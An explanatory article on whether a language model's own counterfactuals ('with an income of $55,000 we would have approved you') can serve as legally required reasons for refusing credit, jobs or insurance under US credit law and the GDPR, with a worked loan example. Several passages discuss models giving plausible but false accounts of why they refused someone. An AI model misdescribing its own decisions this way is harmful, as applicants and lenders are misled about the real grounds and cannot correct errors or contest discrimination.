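# Can an AI model's own counterfactuals serve as legally required explanations for refusing credit, jobs or insurance?

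## Refusals, reasons and counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts about a person would have had to differ for a decision about them to change, such as "With an income of $55,000, we would have approved your loan." Lenders, employers and insurers increasingly use artificial intelligence to help choose whom to accept, and the law often requires them to give reasons when they refuse someone. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a counterfactual on request about any decision, including one of their own.

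Whether such a statement could satisfy the law depends on whether a counterfactual is the right kind of explanation and whether the one a model writes is true of that model. If models turn out to be unable to describe their own behaviour accurately, it also depends on whether somebody can check the statement well enough to compensate for that inaccuracy.

United States law requires a firm to send a person an adverse action notice after an adverse action, which is a refusal or an unfavourable change in credit, employment or insurance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, meaning the factors that contributed most to it. When asked what new explainability standards Congress should set, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reminded members of Congress in August 2026 that this duty already covers decisions creditors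 make with AI (NCLC, 2026).

### One refused applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She earns $42,000 a year, spends 45% of her income on debt payments (her debt-to-income ratio) and has missed one payment. The lender's model gives every applicant points by this rule:

points = income in thousands of dollars + 60 − debt-to-income ratio in percentage points − 10 × missed payments

It approves anyone with 60 points or more. She gets 42 + 60 − 45 − 10 = 47, so the lender refuses her. Real credit models are far more complicated, but because we know this rule, anyone can check whether an explanation of it is true. Here are three explanations a language model might offer her.

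| Statement | Points with the changed facts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "With an income of $55,000, we would have approved you." | 55 + 60 − 45 − 10 = 60 | Approval |
| "With no missed payment, we would have approved you." | 42 + 60 − 45 − 0 = 57 | Refusal |
| "With an income of $90,000, a ratio of 20% and no missed payment, we would have approved you." | 90 + 60 − 20 − 0 = 130 | Approval |

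The statement about $55,000 is true because the model approves an otherwise identical application with that figure in the income field. Such a counterfactual is called *valid*. The statement about the missed payment is false, although it sounds just as plausible and names a factor that did lower her score by ten points. If the missed payment was a credit bureau's mistake and she spends two months getting the bureau to remove it, she will score 57 points when she reapplies and the lender will refuse her again.

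Validity is a fact about the model, and the way to settle it is to run the model on the changed facts. With a language model this takes one precaution. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, put the changed case to the model in a new context window, that is, a fresh conversation with no trace of the earlier exchange, because the original prediction could otherwise bias the new one. (They found that models asked for the smallest sufficient change usually named one that failed this test.)

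The $90,000 statement is valid with 70 points to spare, but it is nearly useless because the applicant presumably already knew that people with high incomes, few debts and clean records get loans. The statement lacks *minimality*. A counterfactual is minimal if no smaller change, on a stated measure of distance, would have changed the decision.

Whoever chooses the stated measure has some say over which explanation counts as the smallest. The applicant would have reached exactly 60 points with $13,000 more income, a debt ratio 13 percentage points lower, or a clean payment record together with $3,000 more income. Finding the smallest of these changes requires comparing dollars with percentage points and missed payments. Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, which for numerical features divides each change by the range of that feature in the data and averages the results. If incomes in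 the lender's data span $200,000 and debt ratios span 100 percentage points, the income change covers 6.5% of its range and the ratio change covers 13%, so the income change is smaller. If incomes span only $80,000, the same $13,000 covers about 16% of the range and the ratio change is smaller, even though the model is the same.

A model's *decision boundary* separates the inputs it accepts from those it refuses. Under this rule, an applicant scores sixty points or more when her income in thousands is at least her debt ratio plus ten for each missed payment. For this applicant, the boundary is therefore 45 + 10 = 55, or an income of $55,000. An invalid counterfactual falls short of the boundary. The $90,000 statement is so far above it that she learns little about where it is.

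*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law. Its definition adds a further condition, that all the other variables stay the same. A counterfactual is therefore a claim about the model's inputs, and it may not hold in the applicant's life. If she got a raise and kept the same debts, her debt-to-income ratio would fall as her income rose. With her debt payments fixed at $18,900 a year, she would reach 60 points at an income of about $48,800. So the $55,000 statement is true of the model but overstates what she needs to earn. The paper allows for this by letting a counterfactual change several linked variables together, so that it describes a realistic situation.

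*Faithfulness* is a broader notion than validity: it is how accurately any kind of explanation represents the model's behavior on the case in question. "We refused you because of your short employment history" contains no counterfactual, but it is unfaithful because the rule doesn't use employment history. A valid counterfactual is faithful in what it states, but it may leave out much of how the model reached its decision. The applicant could not work out from the $55,000 statement alone that her debt ratio took 45 points off her score.

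### What an explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues write that a person might want an explanation for three reasons: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result under the current model. An explanation can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

The $55,000 statement helps the applicant understand only that her income was too low, given everything else in her file. She learns nothing about the weight of the other factors. Wachter and colleagues knowingly accept this limit. They argue that a modern model's internal state can involve millions of interconnected variables and is extremely hard to convey to a layperson, and that a counterfactual avoids this problem by describing only how the decision depended on facts outside the model.

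The statement is much more useful for contesting a wrong figure than a bad rule. If her payslips show $56,000 and the lender's file has $42,000, it is close to ideal, because she can point to the error and show that the correct income would have led to approval. If the model had also deducted points for her postcode, it would still have approved her at some income, and a statement naming that income would be valid without mentioning the postcode.

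Counterfactuals look most useful for the third aim, changing the outcome. The usual term is *recourse*, a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing things within their power. For this aim, the closest counterfactual may be the wrong one to give. Few people can add $13,000 to their income at will, and nobody can undo a payment they actually missed. But the applicant might manage to bring her ratio down from 45 to 32, which at her present income means paying off loans that cost her $455 a month. Wachter and colleagues similarly recommend giving several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by how changeable the variables are, rather than the single closest one according to some formula.

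### Who decides and who explains

A counterfactual can be produced in two ways. An algorithm can try changed inputs on the model and keep one that changes the decision. The result is a *searched counterfactual*, which is valid because the search has tested it. Alternatively, one can ask a language model what would have changed its decision. If it answers without any search or test, the answer is a *self-generated counterfactual*. How much this difference matters depends on the language model's role, and firms can give it at least three.

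**The language model both makes the decision and explains it.** The lender gives the model the application as text, asks whether to approve it, and after a refusal asks what would have led to approval. Nobody has written a points rule in this case. At most, an outsider who tested the model on thousands of applications might find a rule that fits its answers. This is self-explanation in the full sense, because when the model answers "$55,000", it is predicting its own behaviour on a case it has not seen. That prediction can be wrong.

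**A conventional scoring model decides and a language model puts its reasons into words.** Here the points rule exists as software, other software computes the $55,000 from it, and the language model turns the figure into a readable letter. The language model might still write $50,000 or add a reason that was not computed, but these are transcription errors that anyone with the computed reasons can catch by checking the letter against them. The problem is worse if the lender asks the language model why the application failed without giving it the computed reasons, because its answer is then a guess about how a different system behaved.

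When a language model advises and a human decides, a counterfactual about the model's recommendation explains the decision only to the extent that the human follows the advice. Suppose an underwriter reads the model's recommendation to refuse and then refuses. Even if the model would have recommended approval at $55,000, the underwriter might have refused anyway because of the missed payment. In some firms the human may decide very little. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which covers workshops with 13 banks under its supervision, noted that banks understood "human in the loop" in varied ways. For some it meant only that a person would explain the credit decision to a customer who asked, which leaves the decision itself automated.

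### How far firms use language models today

Evidence on which of these arrangements firms use is patchy, mainly because most surveys group language models with older methods under "AI". The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, reported in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that 54% of the financial firms it surveyed were piloting or had deployed AI in credit risk and underwriting, a figure that covers everything from decision trees to chatbots.

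Lenders seem to rely mostly on conventional models for credit decisions, according to the sources that distinguish these from language models. None of the 13 banks at the ECB's workshops from May to August 2025 used generative AI (the family that includes language models) for credit scoring. They cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. Their scoring models supported human decisions, except on small retail loans, which banks often automated. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that those models were mainly decision trees, though the supervisors who wrote it warned against generalising from so small a sample. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, described generative AI in finance as limited and aimed mostly at staff productivity. It also cited the Treasury Department's finding that institutions kept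 generative AI to activities where they judged a lower level of explainability to be enough, which are unlikely to include credit refusals.

All of this is at least a year old, and adoption has changed since. Pedro Machado, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reported in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026) that more than 85% of large banks under European supervision used AI in some form, and that they used generative AI mainly for IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support. In the United States, The Credit Union Connection reported an August 2025 survey of 106 lenders in which 67% had completed a generative AI strategy or would implement one by 2026. Zest AI, which sells lending software, commissioned the survey. The term "strategy" is also vague.

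Individual cases from 2026 mostly show language models supporting decisions rather than making them. Crosman's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026) described an agent at TD Bank that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported that banks were letting AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. A memo that a banker reads before deciding is advice, though it may influence the decision. The software company SAS (2026) promotes a design in which fixed credit strategies make each decision and a natural-language explanation accompanies it. This is marketing, not evidence that lenders use the design, and SAS lists analysts, executives and regulators as audiences for the explanations but not refused applicants.

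PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026) reported that the consumer lender Affirm has begun using a model built on the transformer, the neural network design that also underlies language models, to make real-time lending decisions at US checkouts. This blurs the categories a little, but a transformer that assesses credit need not produce any text, so it may be no more able to produce an explanation of its decisions than a decision tree is.

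EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the uses they reported, 64% were back-end tools, including assistants for underwriters. The law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reported that systems supporting human judgement were common and that only 84 of 957 uses involved agents, which act with more autonomy. Insurers expected agents to spread in underwriting and claims within three to five years.

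Hiring looks different, since many employers already let software reject applicants. HR Dive reported a poll of nearly 1,400 full-time workers in which 35% of companies using AI rejected candidates on its recommendation at any stage, and another 39% did so only at the initial stages. HCAMag's *AI could run hiring processes by end of 2026, poll suggests*, apparently citing the same poll, reported that 79% used AI to review résumés. Among companies using it for interviews, 71% always kept human oversight and 6% let it run the process alone. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reported that 65% of employers have AI reject some candidates before any human review, but the company sells résumé help and has an interest in a high number. Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* reported lower use of AI. Among employers in its benchmark research, 39% in North America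 and 19% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used it to screen, match or rank applicants.

These hiring figures also cover AI in general, and some of the software behind them is probably years old. But Bommasani, Bana and colleagues observed in *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* that developers are now building hiring tools on language models and agents. Résumés are text, so they suit a language model better than a table of payment records does, and employers already accept automated rejections at the first stage. If language models are already refusing people on their own in any of these three fields, they are most likely doing so at the first stage of hiring.

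## What United States credit law requires a refusal notice to say

United States law regulates a lender's reasons for a refusal in much more detail than an employer's, although language models may be turning down more job applicants than borrowers. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Under the Act, a statement of reasons must contain the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B sets out more detailed requirements. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains the regulation, along with official interpretations and sample notices.

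### Deadlines

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender must provide them within 30 days of her request.

Under the second route, a lender may be writing its reasons 90 days after the refusal letter. The delay does no harm with a fixed points rule, because the lender can run the old rule on the old file. It might do harm with a language model, because a lender that has since moved to a newer version, and asks that version for the reasons, is asking a model that did not make the decision.

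A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its notices and reasons orally. A business applicant with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

### What counts as a reason

The regulation requires the notice to give specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score is not enough. A letter telling the loan applicant in the earlier example only that she scored 47 points and needed 60 would not comply, even though it would be true.

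Most of the other requirements are in the CFPB's official interpretations, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one that looks odd to the applicant. The CFPB gives the age of her car as an example. The regulation sets no number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

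However, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. A compliant letter to our applicant could therefore list only "income, debt-to-income ratio, missed payments".

A lender must give the applicant its principal reasons for refusing her, but it need not tell her that $55,000 would have been enough. If it tells her only that, it has named a single factor, and it is doubtful that one factor can stand for all the principal reasons.

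The accuracy rule also does not clearly cover false counterfactuals, because it concerns factors. Suppose a lender writes, "With no missed payment, we would have approved you," when it would still have refused. The notice names a factor that the model did score, and the lender had no duty to say what would have led to approval. The lender might therefore argue that the reason was accurate and only the optional statement was wrong. That argument seems weak, since the notice is supposed to help people improve their applications, but the text of the interpretations does not settle the question.

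### The nearest box on the form

Many lenders use the sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The first has a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "Length of employment" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income", followed by a blank for anything else. A lender that uses the form properly satisfies the duty to state reasons, but it may not tick the closest reason when that isn't the real one. For example, if a lender considers only bank references and ignores those from finance companies, it must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it did not use.

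A language model can make the same mistake without a form. If asked why it refused a loan, it could easily give a common reason for refusals, and that reason might well be on the checklist. Stating that reason would comply with the law only if the model had actually relied on it.

### How a lender picks the principal reasons

In most scoring systems, applicants lose points on nearly every factor, so the lender needs a way to decide which factors mattered most. The interpretations describe two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where she falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

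The two can give different answers. Suppose our lender's records contain these averages (the numbers are invented, and the rule adds 60 points to everyone's total).

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 42 | 48 | 6 | 70 | 28 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −45 | −44 | 1 | −35 | 10 |
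| Missed payments | −10 | −3 | 7 | −5 | 5 |
| Total, with the 60 points | 47 | 61 | 14 | 90 | 43 |

Compared with people who barely passed, her worst factor is missed payments, closely followed by income, and her debt ratio hardly registers. Compared with everyone, her worst factor is income by a wide margin and missed payments come last. A lender that gives two reasons would write "missed payments and income" under the first method and "income and debt-to-income ratio" under the second. Either letter would be lawful. (The first would lead with missed payments even though a clean record alone would have left her three points short.)

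The "principal reason" therefore depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with, so it can't be determined from the model alone. The interpretations also accept any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either method, which gives lenders a fair amount of discretion.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, but a language model that reads an application and answers "refuse" gives no such points. The interpretations have a separate rule for "judgmental systems", where the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but there may be no such person when a model decides. The general rule about factors actually considered still applies, since it covers any creditor. To follow it, the lender must find out which factors affected the model's decision and by how much. The model's own account is one possible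 source, but a poor one if the model cannot predict its own behaviour.

Many lenders combine a score with a human review, and the reasons they give must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she is refused on the score alone, the lender must give factors from the score. If she passes the score but an underwriter refuses her, the lender must give the factors the underwriter reviewed, even if the score used some of the same ones. If her score neither passes nor fails and an underwriter refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.

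So when a language model only advises and the underwriter refuses for a different reason, the notice has to give the underwriter's reason.

### An inadequate reason

The leading case on vague reasons is *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a car loan case decided by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September 1980 Terry Fischl, who earned about $4,000 a month from two sales jobs, applied for $12,000 of credit towards a $15,000 BMW. The credit supervisor at General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) thought his credit history was too short and too thin, because it showed no sustained monthly payments as large as those the BMW would require. Fischl was paying $564.80 a month on his mortgage, but GMAC's system ignored debts secured by real estate. GMAC sent him a form letter that gave one reason, "credit references are insufficient."

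The trial court accepted this because the official checklist contained almost the same words. The appeals court reversed. It thought GMAC's phrase was ambiguous, since the checklist's wording suggested Fischl had too few references while GMAC's suggested something was wrong with the ones he had. The court held that even if the two phrases meant the same thing, the letter left Fischl unable to improve his application, correct errors or guard against discrimination. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things. The credit bureau's report did contain errors, listing one of Fischl's current jobs as a past one and a Sears account in good standing as an inquiry.

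When Fischl telephoned, GMAC's staff gave him more specific reasons, but the court held that this did not make the letter adequate. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions well would presumably not make a lender's vague notice adequate either.

The court took the purposes of the notice from a Senate report on the 1976 amendments: to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, to show rejected applicants where their credit is weak, and to let applicants correct wrong information that a lender has acted on. A counterfactual serves the second purpose unusually well. The court quoted a commentator's complaint that applicants told of "insufficient" references are left to guess what would be sufficient. "With an income of $55,000, we would have approved you" removes the guesswork, if it is true. It does less against discrimination, because it can be true and still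 leave out a factor such as the applicant's postcode.

*Fischl* required lenders to name factors more exactly, but not to explain how they counted. The court quoted with approval the rule that "length of residence" is enough. "Length of credit history" would probably have largely met the court's demand for exactness.

The law is less clear about how exact a factor must be. A federal court in Georgia held in 1979 that "type of bank references" was not specific enough. In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), the applicant complained that "type of credit reference" did not tell her that she had scored low because she lacked a major bank card or gas card. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found the Georgia ruling unhelpful because it contained no analysis.

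### The key factors behind a credit score

Refused borrowers often receive a second list of factors, which is easy to confuse with the lender's reasons. A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires that list. If a lender used a credit score from a credit bureau in refusing someone, it must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered that person's score, listed in order of their effect. The limit is five if one of the factors is the number of recent credit inquiries.

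These factors explain the bureau's score, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires reasons for the lender's decision. The interpretations state explicitly that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy this duty. If high card balances lowered our applicant's credit score but the lender refused her because of her income, the balances belong in the list of key factors and her income in the list of reasons. A language model that sees both the credit report and the application could easily mix them up.

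Telling an applicant that the lender used a credit report isn't a sufficient reason either. If the lender refused her because of overdue debts in the report, it must give those debts as the reason. It must also disclose that it relied on the report. In *Fischl*, GMAC had marked the part of its letter about outside information "disclosure inapplicable", and the trial court agreed because Fischl's credit report contained nothing bad. The appeals court disagreed because GMAC had relied on what the report showed about the size of his past payments.

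What an applicant can find out about outside data depends on where the lender got it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted about rental histories. If a record comes from a consumer reporting agency, the sample notices tell the applicant which agency supplied it and that she can get a free copy of the record and dispute mistakes. If it comes from another outside source, she has a right to ask in writing for the nature of the information.

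### Two circulars on complex models

Nothing described so far mentions artificial intelligence. The CFPB addressed it in two circulars, which are policy statements to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers lenders whose models are so complicated that they cannot tell why an applicant was refused. It states that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies whatever the technology, so a lender may not use a model that leaves it unable to give them, and not understanding the model is no defence.

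The most relevant passage for self-generated counterfactuals is a footnote about post-hoc explanations, which another method produces after the model has decided. For instance, a lender might fit a simple rule to a complicated model's decisions and take the reasons from that rule. The footnote notes that such methods only approximate the model, and that creditors "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

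A self-generated counterfactual is also an after-the-fact explanation, though not quite an approximation of this kind. It is in one way easier to validate, because the lender can run the changed case. But even if the decision changes as predicted, that doesn't show that income was a principal reason for the refusal, or the only one.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) repeated that lenders may not tick a reason on the sample checklist that is only close to the real one, and gave examples relevant to models that use unusual data. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of what it pays. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague,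 and the lender would likely need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods. These examples matter for language models because a model can respond to almost anything in an application's text and then describe it in acceptable-sounding financial terms.

### What the withdrawal changed

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gave general reasons. The agency wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. The agency also said that many of the documents contained misreadings of the law, but it did not name these two among them. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

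This changed little in strict law. The second circular stated that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties, so a lender could never violate one. The Act, section 1002.9, the official interpretations and the sample forms all remain, and nearly everything in the circulars restates them. The law never had an exception for complicated models, and the rule against checking the closest reason on the form instead of giving the actual one is in Appendix C.

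The footnote on validation is the main point with no obvious counterpart in Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons but doesn't expressly require a lender to be able to prove them accurate. A lender that sends an unchecked explanation that happens to be true may well have complied with the regulation, whereas the footnote suggested that the lender needed some way to check it. In practice the difference is probably small, because a lender that can't check its reasons will send some false ones without knowing which they are.

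The larger change is in enforcement. The CFPB wrote that, while the guidance remains withdrawn, it did not intend to prioritise action against firms that depart from it. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, reports that the agency has also dismissed most of its enforcement actions. But state attorneys general, banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission also have powers in this area, and applicants can sue for themselves, as Fischl did.

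### The 2026 amendments

The CFPB's final rule amending Regulation B, issued on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, did not change the notice requirements. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the amendments cover disparate impact (practices that look neutral but harm some groups more than others), the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which strongly criticises the rule, lists adverse action notices among the unchanged parts.

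The rule may still make notices less useful against discrimination. Regulation B now says that the Act does not cover disparate impact. If an applicant learns from her notice that a model lowered her score for something that mostly affects one ethnic group, the amended regulation would require her to show that the lender intended to treat that group differently. Other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, still allow claims without proof of intent.

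Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the plaintiffs in the first, in Washington, did not ask for a preliminary injunction and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced the second, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Both suits concern the amended provisions, so the notice duty should remain in force whichever side wins.

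A refused business keeps its right to reasons after a separate rule of 1 May 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises that rule as removing "denial-reason data", which here means statistics that lenders report about small-business loans.

### The test for a self-generated counterfactual

A lender that wants to use a language model's own counterfactual as its statement of reasons would have to make sure of the following:

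- The factors it names are ones that the deciding system really used on this application. A factor that merely sounds likely will not do.
- It covers every principal reason, under one of the two accepted methods or a method with substantially similar results.
- It names each factor as exactly as the system used it, so "your profession" must not become "projected income".
- It describes the stage that refused the applicant, which may be a separate score or a human underwriter.
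- It reaches her on time and, for nearly all lenders, in writing or with a right to written confirmation.
- The lender has some way of knowing that all this is true. Only the withdrawn footnote said so expressly, but it is hard to see how a lender could reliably meet the accuracy rule otherwise.

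## What European law requires an automated refusal to explain

The United States rules on refusal notices described so far cover only credit, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules on automated decisions of any kind, including those about loans, jobs and insurance. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person, unless they are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law or made with her explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or her consent must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her, if she asks, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

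For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. It mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that no such right existed. (Wachter and Mittelstadt also co-wrote the paper that proposed counterfactuals for GDPR purposes.) Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, have since settled much of the argument.

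### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

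The dispute led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation. The bank might owe one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

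The same reasoning probably covers some language models that only advise. A company that runs a model over loan applications and sells lenders recommendations they nearly always follow is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If the lender runs the model itself and its underwriter approves nearly every recommendation, no second company is involved, but it would be odd if routine approval took the decision outside Article 22. An underwriter who often departs from the advice is probably making the decision herself, in which case Article 22 does not apply.

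A counterfactual is also harder to state when an agency calculates the score and a bank uses it to decide. "With an income of $55,000, we would have approved you" depends on both the scoring formula and the pass mark. The agency knows the formula and the bank knows the pass mark, so the agency may only be able to say what the applicant's score would have been at that income.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

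The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with an Austrian customer, CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so. It said the company had already told CK enough, although the company had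 added nothing since the ruling.

CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court. The court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed showed her to have very good credit standing, although the refusal was based on a profile according to which she could not afford €10 a month. This was a clear sign that the explanation did not describe the assessment that had led to the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed to know. He said she needed the personal data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, he also wanted the company to give her a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

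In February 2022 the court sent the CJEU six questions. It asked how detailed the information had to be, whether it had to enable CK to contest the decision effectively, and whether she had to be able to verify that the decision was actually based on the information she was given. It also asked what to do when verification would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could exclude access in trade secret cases as a general rule.

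### What the firm must explain

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation (paragraph 57). The main purpose of the information is to let them express their view of the decision and contest it (paragraph 55). The court does not mention helping someone get a better result next time, the use counterfactuals seem best suited to.

Under paragraph 58, the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Describing how such systems usually work, or how this one was meant to work, is therefore not enough.

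**Paragraph 59** rules out two ways of avoiding the work. A firm can't comply merely by sending a complex formula, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a language model, this would presumably exclude handing over its parameters or a long technical log. (The points rule in our loan example is short enough that an applicant might understand it with a sentence or two of help.)

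Under paragraph 61 of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used, and complexity does not relieve the firm of its duty to explain. A lender that can't find out why its language model refused someone must therefore still explain the refusal. The CFPB's withdrawn circular on complex models took the same position, but the European rule comes from a binding judgment.

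Under paragraph 65, if the Vienna court confirmed that the two scores differed, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference, including how it had reached the "actual" result. This part of the case is the closest to a language model explaining itself. Dun & Bradstreet had described its method as equal weighting, which did not seem to lead to the refusal. A language model does much the same when it gives a plausible reason it did not use, although it may have no better explanation to give when asked.

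### A closer look at paragraph 62

Paragraph 62 of the CJEU's judgment in CK's case is the best authority for using counterfactuals as explanations under the GDPR. The CJEU wrote that, for profiling like that in her case, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very close to the definition of a counterfactual explanation, so a European lender can cite the EU's highest court for the view that an explanation may describe what would have happened with other facts, without setting out the model's internal workings.

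The CJEU's support for this kind of explanation is qualified. It wrote that the national court "could", "inter alia", find such an explanation sufficient, so another court might not, and other kinds of explanation may also be acceptable. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment repeats the words "actually applied" but does not mention variations in the data.

The phrase "transparent and intelligible" also seems to concern form more than content. A counterfactual is easy to understand, but paragraph 61 requires the firm to tell the applicant which of her data it used. If the lender mentions only an income of $55,000 in its letter, she does not learn that it also looked at her debts and her missed payment.

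Much depends on how many variations the firm has to describe. On a narrow reading, a single change that would have reversed the decision is enough. On a broader reading, the firm must cover all the personal data it took into account and state how far a change in each would have mattered. For the applicant in our example, who scored 47 points and needed 60, the broader version would look like this:

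| Personal data used | In her file | What would have led to approval, with the rest unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | $42,000 | $55,000 or more |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | 32% or less |
| Missed payments | 1 | Nothing: a clean record would have left her with 57 points |

The broader reading seems better because it fits paragraph 61 and gives her much more information for contesting the refusal. It would also stop a lender from choosing the most flattering counterfactual and leaving out a factor such as her postcode.

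If CK's score depended on her date of birth, address and sex, a counterfactual might have shown that she would have scored better had she been older or a man. She could not act on that information, but it would be strong evidence in a discrimination complaint.

The court also limited its comments to profiling "such as that at issue". The expert in CK's case expected to find a formula with a definite set of inputs. A language model that reads a whole application has no such set, and its decision might depend on the applicant's name, her spelling or a remark about her children. As under Regulation B, the lender must first find out which data mattered.

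Paragraph 62 assumes that the counterfactual is true. If the model would still have refused her at $55,000, the lender has not told her what would have changed the result and has misdescribed the principles it "actually applied". A false counterfactual therefore seems easier to challenge under European law than under Regulation B, where the lender could argue that the accuracy rule covers only the factors it names.

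### Who can check the explanation

The Vienna court feared that the right would be useless if nobody could check what the firm said. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) shared this concern in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his independent opinion advising the CJEU on how to rule. He proposed that the information should be complete enough for the person to verify it herself and to see an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He also thought the firm should disclose its criteria and their weighting, but need not disclose the algorithm, which most people would not understand.

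By that standard, "With an income of $55,000, we would have approved you" would probably fail on its own. It gives no weights, and the applicant can't run the lender's model to test it.

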